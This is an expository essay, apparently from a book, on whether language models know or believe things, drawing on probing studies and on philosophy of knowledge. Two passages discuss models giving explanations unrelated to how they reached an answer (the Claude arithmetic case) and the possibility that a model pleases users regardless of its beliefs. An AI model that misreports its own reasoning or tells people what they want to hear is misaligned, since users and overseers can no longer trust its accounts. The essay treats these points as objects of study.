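Models of this period also handled negation badly. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted words such as "not" into Petroni and colleagues' sentences. According to Elazar and colleagues' summary, the models tended to produce both a fact and its negation. If a person said both that birds can fly and that birds cannot fly, we would be unsure what they believed.

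### Learning a fact in one direction

Later models, which write text from left to right, had a different weakness. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". They invented celebrities, so that no model could have read about them before, and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that, in this experiment, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

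Ruth, who learned the distances between five towns from a table, uses the same entry for the distance from A to B and from B to A. A model with the reversal curse would need two entries, and some attempted fixes may only add the second one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that improve reversal and found that they work only if the model is trained to predict A as well as B. The models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one fact that can be read either way. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got further by changing the training data, which raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.

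Much larger models do far better, but they still have the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wanted to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. To test storage, they gave the model the text of the article up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. To count as *knowing* the fact, the model had to answer four questions without this text, two in the direction of the article and two in reverse, each correctly in more than half of its attempts.

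GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. Across the study, models that could write out their reasoning first recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall immediately. Models had the most trouble with obscure facts and reversed questions. For instance, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the band that played its first gig there.

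In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored the facts and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall them. But the multiple-choice format weakens this conclusion by making reversal easier. A model given the names of four bands can check where each one first played, which requires the fact only in the direction it learned. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidates and check them.

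### Five definitions and the capital of Germany

Petroni and colleagues required one right answer for knowledge and Calderon and colleagues required four, but neither standard comes from a theory of what knowledge is. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from philosophy and adapted them to a model M and a proposition p. They say that M believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives. (Whether that is really belief is a separate question.)

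Suppose that a model completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with "Berlin", but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with "Hamburg". The definitions treat it as follows:

| Definition | M knows p exactly when | Does the model know that Berlin is the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| **True belief** (from Crispin Sartwell) | p is true; M believes p and everything that follows from p; M believes nothing that implies that p is false | No, because if Hamburg is the capital then Berlin isn't |
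| **Justified true belief** (from Robert Nozick) | p is true; M believes p; M or its inference to p is partly interpretable, which serves as the justification | Yes, if it is confident enough about Berlin and can give a sound reason, or if someone can trace the answer to a text that states it |
| **Knowledge-first** (from Timothy Williamson) | M's "knowledge bank" includes p | Yes, if the bank is simply whatever the model outputs, but then it also "knows" that Hamburg is the capital |
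| **Virtue** (from Linda Zagzebski) | p is true; M believes p; only truthfulness motivates the belief | It depends on whether "Berlin" came from a process aimed at the truth or from a guess |
| **Predictive** (from J. L. Austin) | M probably meets the true-belief definition for p, and for the relevant propositions that follow from p | Yes, if mistakes like "Hamburg" are rare enough in the situations that matter |

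Taken literally, the true-belief definition is impossible to satisfy, because it requires believing everything that follows from a proposition. Every truth of logic follows from any proposition, so a person who had never considered some very complicated logical truth would not know that Berlin is the capital of Germany. In practice, Fierro and colleagues would test only a sample of consequences.

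Some of the definitions also differ greatly from the philosophers' own views. Williamson holds that people can know only truths, but the knowledge-first version doesn't require p to be true. Fierro and colleagues credit Nozick with the justified version, but he had dropped justification from his account of knowledge.

Each definition needs a different test. For justified true belief, a tester also has to find a training text that clearly states the fact, or check the reasoning that leads to it. For the virtue definition, Fierro and colleagues suggest showing that the answer came from a particular text and that the model can tell reliable texts from unreliable ones. They advise against the knowledge-first test because it may not distinguish knowing something from merely asserting it.

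Researchers who edit facts in a model already use a test that fits the predictive definition. After editing a model to give a new football team for Lionel Messi, they can check whether its answers about his league and country of residence change too. When town C moved, Ruth had to make several such corrections one at a time.

Fierro and colleagues tried some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the true-belief definition. It passed the justified one because it gave a sound step-by-step explanation when asked, and the predictive one because "mammals do not lay eggs" gives the right answer for nearly all mammals.

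This example is weak evidence that the model cannot draw simple implications. In ordinary English, "mammals do not lay eggs" allows exceptions, as "birds fly" does. According to the model's explanation, platypuses lay eggs "instead of giving birth to live young like most other mammals". A biology teacher might give the same answers. The explanation is also weak evidence of justification, because it may be unrelated to how the model reached its first answer. Similarly, Ingrid could have recited her good evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous, even though she believed it because of a black cat.

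### What philosophers and computer scientists thought

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They read a fictional story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and then rated informal versions of the five definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely).

The virtue definition was the most popular overall, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. Justified true belief did as well among computer scientists, but only 47% of philosophers agreed with it. The groups differed most over true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. Most philosophers (60%) rejected the predictive definition, and majorities of both groups rejected the knowledge-first definition.

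These ratings are only a rough guide to what people thought of the formal definitions. The survey left out the true-belief version's coherence requirement. It also used the word "useful" for the predictive version, which may have suggested that all knowledge has to serve a purpose.

Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of philosophers in the survey answered no and 11% yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% answering no and 34% yes. Both groups were more willing to accept that a model could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Few respondents objected to non-human knowledge in general, so most doubts were about language models in particular. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists, and they were judging models from 2024 or earlier.

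### Answers a model recognises but does not give

All the tests so far judge a model by what it outputs, which depends partly on how it picks its words. A program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore looked at how a model ranks many possible answers. They define its knowledge of a fact, for one question and one way of scoring answers, as

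K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The value is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of scoring answers. The external scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to produce the answer, or to output "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple predictor that reads the model's activations. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the facts in the test.

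One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 was most likely to answer "BMW". The list of answers contained two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs, so K was 0.375. When asked whether each answer was true, the model ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

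The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from each of three models with seven to nine billion weights, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

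In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe is unlikely to have simply favoured answers the model tends to give. The correct examples in its training were the model's most likely answers, and the incorrect ones came from more random sampling, so such a bias would have counted against an answer that never came up.

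People also sometimes recognise a name at once after failing to think of it, and we would normally say that they knew it. But here the probe identified the correct answers, and the model did worse when it had to judge them itself. The activations clearly contain information about which answer is correct, but the orbiting rock in Flint's example also contained information about human affairs, so we still have to ask whether the rest of the model can use that information.

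*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) provides better evidence that it can, because the model had to produce most of the answer itself. Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. Among questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 models. The largest models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same share of them. A random first token made the models less accurate.

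The hint also gives away part of the answer, so a model might work out the rest without having stored the fact. Sok and colleagues checked for this by comparing correct first tokens with incorrect ones that were equally probable and began the same type of answer. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. Without the hint, the models could also correct most of the errors it had fixed if they reasoned before answering.

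### How confidence responds to evidence

A model could rank every answer correctly and still have no justification for its choice. Confidence that rises and falls with the evidence would be one sign of justification. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested for this using Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is higher than P(H). E counts against H if P(H | E) is lower, and is irrelevant if the two are equal.

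Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions about science, trivia and school mathematics, along with different kinds of passages. The models gave an answer and stated how confident they were in it. GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions were:

| Passage | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Good evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Good evidence with some conflicting sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
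| The right answer, reached by a guess or other bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88% |
| Conflicting evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant text | 86.1% | 70% |

Good evidence raised both models' confidence on all three subjects. But irrelevant text, which should have made no difference, lowered GPT-4o's confidence on the science questions even more than conflicting evidence did. Text from a completely different field was less distracting than text about another question in the same field.

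Stated confidence could also be far too high. When given no passage, GPT-4o answered 24% of the mathematics questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 92.4%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models do not have justified beliefs in the Bayesian sense. Their results for conflicting evidence support this less well than their results for irrelevant text do. When GPT-3.5 received conflicting evidence on the mathematics questions, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%, but its confidence rose from 74% to 93.1%. This rise does not clearly violate the rule, because the model was stating its confidence in whatever answer it had just given. If a passage persuades someone that the answer is 12 instead of 15, they should become more confident in 12. A proper test would have to measure confidence in the same answer before and after the passage.

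The study also varied how trustworthy the evidence was. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, for example from a respected source rather than an anonymous post, but they were not always more accurate. Both models are now old. Kim and colleagues also didn't test any people, who are easily distracted too.

### Telling other people's beliefs from facts

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, studied whether models can distinguish between what is true, what someone believes and what someone knows. This tests a model's grasp of the concepts of belief and knowledge, so a model that knows thousands of facts could still do badly.

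The study's published version (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. James Zou, a coauthor, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If you tell ChatGPT that you believe humans use only 10% of their brains, and then ask what fraction *you believe* they use, it will explain that the idea is a myth instead of answering.

According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. Older models were 38.6% less likely. But when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that...", false beliefs reduced the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6% and the older models' by 15.5%.

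This difference suggests that the newer models understand that people can believe false things. If they didn't, they should have had as much trouble with Mary's beliefs as with the user's.

A follow-up by Nguyen and Salim (2026), *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, suggests a simpler explanation. When the user asks "Do I believe that X?", the model checks whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. Nguyen and Salim tested ten models with public weights, but not the leading commercial models. When a model checked the facts in its written reasoning, it gave the right answer for only 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. When the question used "believe", "think" or a similar expression, telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to check facts lowered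 it to 37.2%.

The problem also depended on the verb. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones, and with "I vaguely remember" the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims. Fact-checking would also explain this, because a model that is checking facts will agree with someone who doubts a falsehood but correct someone who doubts a truth.

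## Whether a language model has justified beliefs, 2022 to 2026

Fierro and colleagues counted a model as believing a proposition if it assigned the proposition high confidence, but they left open whether that is really belief. The traditional definition of knowledge requires belief, and so do reliabilism and most of the other revisions that philosophers proposed after Gettier. If a language model has no beliefs, it knows nothing in the epistemic sense by these definitions, even if it answers many questions correctly.

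### A model with nothing to check its words against

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. He distinguishes a chatbot from the "bare-bones" model inside it, which only predicts the next token. People can speak of the knowledge this model encodes, as they do of an encyclopedia. But as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the argument, it makes no sense to say that the model has beliefs, because once trained it cannot check its words against any outside reality or compare them with what other speakers say.

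Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, illustrates what is missing with a pot of water. A person asked whether the pot over there is full can go and look, then report back. He regards the original use of the word "belief" as belonging to scenes like this, in which someone finds something out and then speaks and acts differently. He also clarifies that he was asking when the word is appropriate, not arguing that a model is *just* a predictor and therefore cannot believe anything, as some readers thought. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add to the bare model. A chatbot at least does something. A model that also takes in images, fetches web pages or runs code comes closer to the original use, and one that controls a robot comes closer still.

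By this standard, his argument applies to fewer systems than it did in 2022. Coding agents now write a program, test it and revise it when the tests fail, which is a modest version of looking into the pot. The argument still applies to a model that answers from its weights alone, as in most tests of factual knowledge. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a reply even in that case. They imagine a person whose whole life consists of reading and writing text, and see no reason to deny that this person has beliefs. But such a person could compare texts and remember the result, whereas a model's weights don't change while it is in use.

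This difference matters because of an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that people believe something only if they are able to give it up when they meet strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can do this within a conversation, because new information in the text changes its activations and its later answers. That seems right, but it shows only that the model has temporary beliefs. If you correct a chatbot's mistake, the correction may last until the conversation ends, and the next user will get the old answer. A person who can no longer form long-term memories is in a similar position, and nobody would say that this person has no beliefs.

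### The charge of a category mistake

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, think the question itself goes wrong. They argue that ascribing justified true belief to a language model is a category mistake, like asking what colour Tuesday is, and they go through the definition clause by clause:

- Belief is a mental state in which someone assents to a proposition, and machines have no mental states.
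- Justification requires reasons that support the belief. A model can output an account of how it reached an answer, but this does not establish that the answer is correct.
- Truth is correspondence with the facts. Training rewards a model for predicting well, and developers can even train it to treat falsehoods as true, so it does not track the truth.

They propose a separate word, "knowledgeS", for the simulated knowledge that models have, which consists of statistical relations between pieces of text.

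The third point misapplies the definition, because the truth clause concerns the proposition and not the believer. Ruth's belief that town A is four kilometres from town B is true because of where the towns are, whether or not she cares about the truth. A model's output can meet this clause just as a sentence in a book can. Indifference to the truth may count against the model's justification, which is a separate clause of the definition.

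The first point assumes what it needs to show. Other researchers have tried to define what would count as belief in a model. Nora Kassner and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model believes a statement if it consistently affirms the statement, its paraphrases and its implications. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein look inside the model for a representation of truth that is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that helps determine the output. Krzanowski and Lipińska object that such criteria describe only how a system functions. But many philosophers think that having a belief is just functioning in the right way. Ayer and Woozley, for example, took belief to be a disposition to act and speak in certain ways. On their view, it isn't a category mistake to ask whether a machine has that disposition, and the question can be investigated.

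Krzanowski and Lipińska accept that reliabilist theories could allow machines to have knowledge, but they set those theories aside. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a model could have justification that consists in a reliable process.

### Representations that might be beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of mental representation and ask whether language models satisfy them. They find five conditions in the philosophical literature and argue that models meet all of them:

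| A mental representation must | Evidence that models meet the condition |
|---|---|
| carry information about the world | Probes can read facts about the world off a model's activations |
| affect what the system does | Editing the activations changes the output |
| take part in recognisable reasoning | Models can apply what they have learned to new cases |
| have a structure like that of the things it represents | A model's representations of colours resemble and differ in roughly the way the colours do |
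| result from a process of selection | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps useful traits |

The condition about effects rules out information that only an outside observer could use, such as the traces of human affairs in Flint's orbiting rock. Suppose a model has read "I ate these" and gives "apples" a higher probability than "apple". A researcher finds the activations that seem to represent "these" as plural and changes them to singular. If "apple" then becomes more likely, the model was using that representation. Researchers have found representations of grammatical number this way.

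The conditions are not very demanding, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some degree. They also deny that representing something is enough for believing it. ARC's imaginary predictor, for instance, had to represent where a thief thought the diamond was without sharing that belief. Nearly every theory of belief also requires some connection with action. According to Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. On this account, a system without desires would have no beliefs.

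Coding agents act as though they had both. They divide a task into parts, often write out a plan, and then follow it for many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because the user sets the goal, most agents start each session without memories, and training may have given the model competing tendencies instead of a single set of aims. The first reason is weak, since an employee also works towards goals someone else set and plainly has beliefs about how to reach them.

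A more serious problem is that a small change in wording can change a model's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess and the agent writing a poem have different beliefs and desires. Or the model might be a single agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads it to give different people different answers regardless of what it believes.

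In Elazar and colleagues' tests, rewording a question often changed BERT-large's answer. If a new agent explains every change of answer, as in the first reply, then there is a new agent for every paraphrase, and it is hard to see what attributing beliefs to any of them would explain. The second reply is easier to test because it predicts that something inside the model stays the same while the answers change. Gekhman and colleagues found roughly this kind of gap when their probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it. But the probe may have found information that the model could not retrieve, rather than a belief that it was concealing.

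Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have representations of the world but that whether they have beliefs is still an open question. They expect the question to become easier for philosophers who define beliefs by their role inside the system, because researchers can inspect every part of a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, avoids the dispute over belief by applying a less demanding notion, tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody wrote the rule down in it but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour that fits it. Tacit knowledge lies between *explicit* knowledge and mere *conformity* to a rule. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge because its programmers wrote statements such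 as "Paris is the capital of France" into a database that the program consults. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever goes on inside.

The main condition that Budding takes from Davies is causal systematicity. Suppose two networks both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in ___" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to ___" with "Paris". The first has memorised each sentence separately, while the second uses the same component to produce both answers. Only the second is causally systematic with respect to the tower's location. The networks behave identically, but interfering with them would distinguish them. Altering the shared component would change every answer about where the tower is, whereas altering one memorised sentence would leave the others unchanged.

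Davies thought that neural networks of the usual kind would fail. He also required all inputs with the same meaning to share some property that sends them to the same component. In a neural network, the word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no such property. Budding replies that the property need not be identical across inputs. Language models represent words and phrases as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and she argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same process.

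Her evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed the weights of an early language model so that it would output, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They made each change using a single sentence, but it usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as expected if many sentences depend on a shared component. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work, they found that changing other parts of the network could be just as effective. The model does seem to have a shared component, but the experiments may not have located it.

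If Budding is right, a model can have more than a collection of memorised sentences. That doesn't show that it has knowledge in the traditional sense, which she explicitly leaves open. Her conditions don't require truth, so the edited model would have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They don't require justification either, because a shared component can store a rumour as well as a fact. They do capture part of the idea of belief, which is that one lasting state affects many different answers.

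### Stating the rules of chess and then breaking them

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that a model's knowledge does not guide what it does. In his main example, a chatbot would state the rules of chess perfectly, including obscure ones many amateurs don't know, then play a decent game and suddenly make an illegal move. Broersen explains that the chatbot draws its statements about chess from patterns in chess books and its moves from patterns in recorded games, with nothing connecting the two.

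Broersen supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a model on texts that misstate the rules of chess but report only games played by the correct rules. The model would learn to state the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and it would have no means of noticing the conflict. Broersen concludes that real models also lack a connection between what they state and what they do. They seem to have one only because people, who do have one, wrote their training texts. More training would make the lack harder to notice but would not create the connection.

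This does not follow. An electrician could wire a house so that the switch by the door did nothing, but this wouldn't show that the switches in other houses do nothing. Although all language models learn by predicting the next token, as Broersen could reply, this method can build different mechanisms from different texts. If the rules and the games agree, a model might predict both better by using one representation of the rules, and experiments can test whether it does. Budding's evidence suggests that models sometimes share representations in this way. In her illustration, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin also changes its walking directions to the tower, so that they pass the Brandenburg Gate.

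Broersen also concedes in a note that instructions in a prompt do guide a model's behaviour. This matters more than he allows, because a model's own output becomes part of the text from which it continues. If a model writes out the rule for castling before it chooses a move, that text contains the rule, just as it would if a user had supplied it. In Calderon and colleagues' study, writing out their reasoning also helped models recall facts they could not produce at once. So a better version of Broersen's claim is that what a model can state often fails to guide it when it has to respond at once.

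Broersen acknowledges that people also fail to act on what they know. But he thinks people who learn that they have contradicted themselves will change either their behaviour or their opinion, whereas a chatbot apologises and then makes the same mistake again. This is a good test of belief, and it fits Helton's requirement that believers be able to change their minds. But some systems may pass it, such as a coding agent that reads an error message, finds the faulty line and corrects it.

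### Paul's account and the garden of Koraku-en

Yildirim and Paul had already proposed that language models have instrumental knowledge, which they defined by a set of abilities. In 2026 L. A. Paul related this idea to the three clauses of the traditional definition of knowledge, using the Japanese garden Koraku-en as her example. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot which city Koraku-en is in, and it answers "Okayama".

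The truth clause stays as it was. The garden is in Okayama, so the answer is true.

For the second clause, Paul replaces ordinary belief with *instrumental belief*, a state that guides the successful use of an instrument. If the instrument here is language, the state is whatever in the model leads it to the right words about the garden. It should help with more than one question, for example by also leading the model to suggest the right railway station and to correct a visitor looking for the garden in Kyoto.

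The third clause becomes reliability, so a model's answer is justified if the process that produced it usually gets such things right, even if the model cannot defend the answer. Paul thinks current models are still not reliable enough. Tests of factual knowledge suggest that they are weaker on obscure facts, on questions that reverse the direction in which the model learned a fact, and, in older models at least, when the wording changes. The Koraku-en example shows how hard reliability is to assess. Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen, and a model that often confused the two would resemble Henry, who looks at the one real barn in a county full of façades. It would be right about Okayama on this occasion, and perhaps reliable about Japanese gardens in general, but unreliable about gardens with that name. Reliabilists have difficulty saying which of these processes counts, and Paul's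 account has the same problem.

Instrumental belief keeps an important part of the ordinary notion, that beliefs guide what a believer does. It drops the idea that a believer has considered a question and settled it, and it does not require the believer to respond to evidence. As a result, it may apply too widely. A satellite navigation system uses stored coordinates to give directions to Koraku-en, but few people would say that it believes anything about the garden. A defender could accept that the system has beliefs, or could require the same state to serve many different tasks, which the language model is more likely to satisfy than the navigation system.

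The definition also works better if "successful" only requires a state of a kind that normally leads to success. People have many false beliefs, and some cause failure, as when a visitor who is wrong about a garden's opening hours finds the gate locked. If instrumental beliefs had to produce success every time, hardly any could be false, and the separate clause about truth would be almost redundant.

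Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, rejected the earlier idea of instrumental knowledge, partly because it treats language models as agents when they are only models. In the garden example, their objection would be that the chatbot *is* the instrument. The traveller uses it to find Koraku-en, as someone else might use a guidebook, and any beliefs involved are the traveller's. This is plausible for a single question and answer, but less so for a system that has to book the train, find that the line is closed and choose another route, because by then something other than the traveller is using the information.

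### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An internalist does not accept reliability as justification and asks what reasons the model has. Chatbots readily give reasons, but a justified belief must be based on good reasons. Ingrid had good evidence but believed what she did because of a black cat, and a model could similarly give an explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer.

Even in simple arithmetic, a language model can give an explanation that shows its answer is correct but does not describe how it found the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another worked out that its last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the method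 taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Reasoning that a model writes *before* it answers is more likely to affect the answer, because the answer then depends on a text that includes the reasoning. The improvement in recall that Calderon and colleagues measured would be hard to explain if the reasoning had no effect. But the written steps may leave out something that influenced the answer. Krzanowski and Lipińska say that written reasoning shows how a model formed an answer but not why the answer is correct. The arithmetic example suggests almost the reverse, since the school method is a good reason to accept 95 but poorly describes what happened inside the model.

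For a reliabilist, the false explanation doesn't make the belief that the sum is 95 any less justified. The process that produced the belief usually gives the right answer, and describing it wrongly doesn't make it less reliable. The explanation is a separate claim, about the model itself, and the process that produced that claim looks unreliable. For many internalists, the false explanation is a serious problem for the belief about the sum. If justification depends on holding a belief for good reasons, and the stated reasons played no part in producing the belief, then the model hasn't shown that it holds the belief for any good reason.

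Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, looks for a substitute for stated reasons in both internalist and externalist accounts of justification. The internalist substitute would be a degree of confidence that matches how often the network is right, together with checks against the evidence. GPT-4o did not meet this standard on Kim and colleagues' mathematics questions, where its confidence far exceeded its accuracy. The externalist substitute relies on people to test the network, monitor it and compare its results with established science. This gives users good grounds for trusting an answer, but most of those grounds lie outside the network.

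### Who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true?

A mathematical proof can justify a conclusion however it was found. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, now has a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

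The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had certified it the next day, after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also used a computer to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

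This justification is public, because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, and complete, because no step relies on a reader's intuition. Whether Claude's stated reasons were its real ones no longer matters for whether the theorem is true. People still have to make sure that the statement at the end of the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works. If a bug in the program had let through an invalid step but the hypothesis was true anyway, everyone who relied on the check would have had a justified true belief that was true by luck, like Smith's belief about the ten coins. Independent checks make such a mistake much less likely.

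Alpöge knows that the hypothesis is true, but probably not from reading the whole proof. At one line a second, without sleep, the original version would take about 197 days to read and the shorter one about 21 hours. Someone who accepts the theorem because Lean accepted the proof has a justification similar to Ruth's for relying on her table of distances. A reliabilist can accept this justification, and an internalist can cite the person's evidence that the checker is dependable. A mathematician who also works through the argument gains another reason to believe the theorem and may see why it is true.

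Whether Claude knew the theorem depends on the earlier questions about belief. If it used the proof to derive further results, that would be some evidence that it had an instrumental belief in the theorem, and a process that ends with a successful check in Lean is about as reliable as any process can be. But work done in one session does not change the model's weights, so if someone asked the same model in a new session whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, it would have no trace of the proof unless it could look it up. At most, then, Claude knew the theorem while it was working on it, and will know it again if developers train it on the result or a user supplies it.

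Thalmann would look to the community instead, since the thesis concludes that competence belongs mainly to the practice that trains, tests and corrects a system. Mathematicians who heard the news on 21 November were justified in believing it because of other people's checks. But Alpöge did not need the community to know. A successful run of Lean before the release would have been enough, given good reason to trust the program and the way the theorem was stated. The community made the knowledge available to many more people and reduced the chance of error, but this did not make the community the knower.

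Popper would add that the file contains knowledge even if nobody reads it. Anyone who thinks that knowledge needs a knower faces a difficult case if Claude finished the proof at night and Lean accepted the last line while everyone involved was asleep. The theorem then had a complete justification, but whether anyone knew it before one of them woke up depends on whether the state that had guided Claude to the proof was a belief.

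## Arguments over whether text can teach a model how the world is

Even if a language model has no beliefs, it might contain an accurate representation of how things are, as a printed road map does. Map-makers can survey the roads, but some language models are trained only on text. Researchers have argued since 2020 about whether text alone is enough to produce such a representation.

### The octopus on the cable

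Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that text alone cannot teach a model how the world is. NLU is natural language understanding, which some researchers were attributing to models such as BERT. Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

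The octopus handles small talk well. Then the islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but "Cool idea, great job!" has often followed similar messages, so it sends that. When a bear chases the islander, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

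They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker uses it to convey, which is about something outside language. Their premise is that form alone doesn't, even in principle, contain enough information for anyone to learn this relation, so reading more messages wouldn't help the octopus. The philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had made similar arguments decades earlier. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the octopus alongside these classic arguments.

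The premise is weakest for programming languages. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run, and say that it could not work out what a program would output. They acknowledge that the code includes tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, but reply that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. But a test is also text. If it specifies that a program given 2 and 3 should output 5, a model will be better at predicting the 5 if it can add.

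Coconuts are different, because no message contains a coconut. Even so, the octopus might learn a good deal about how things on the islands are arranged. If the islanders often mention the ten distances between the five towns on the straight road, the octopus could work out the layout, as Ruth could. But the same ten numbers could be the age differences between five siblings, so the octopus could learn the arrangement from the messages without learning what is arranged.

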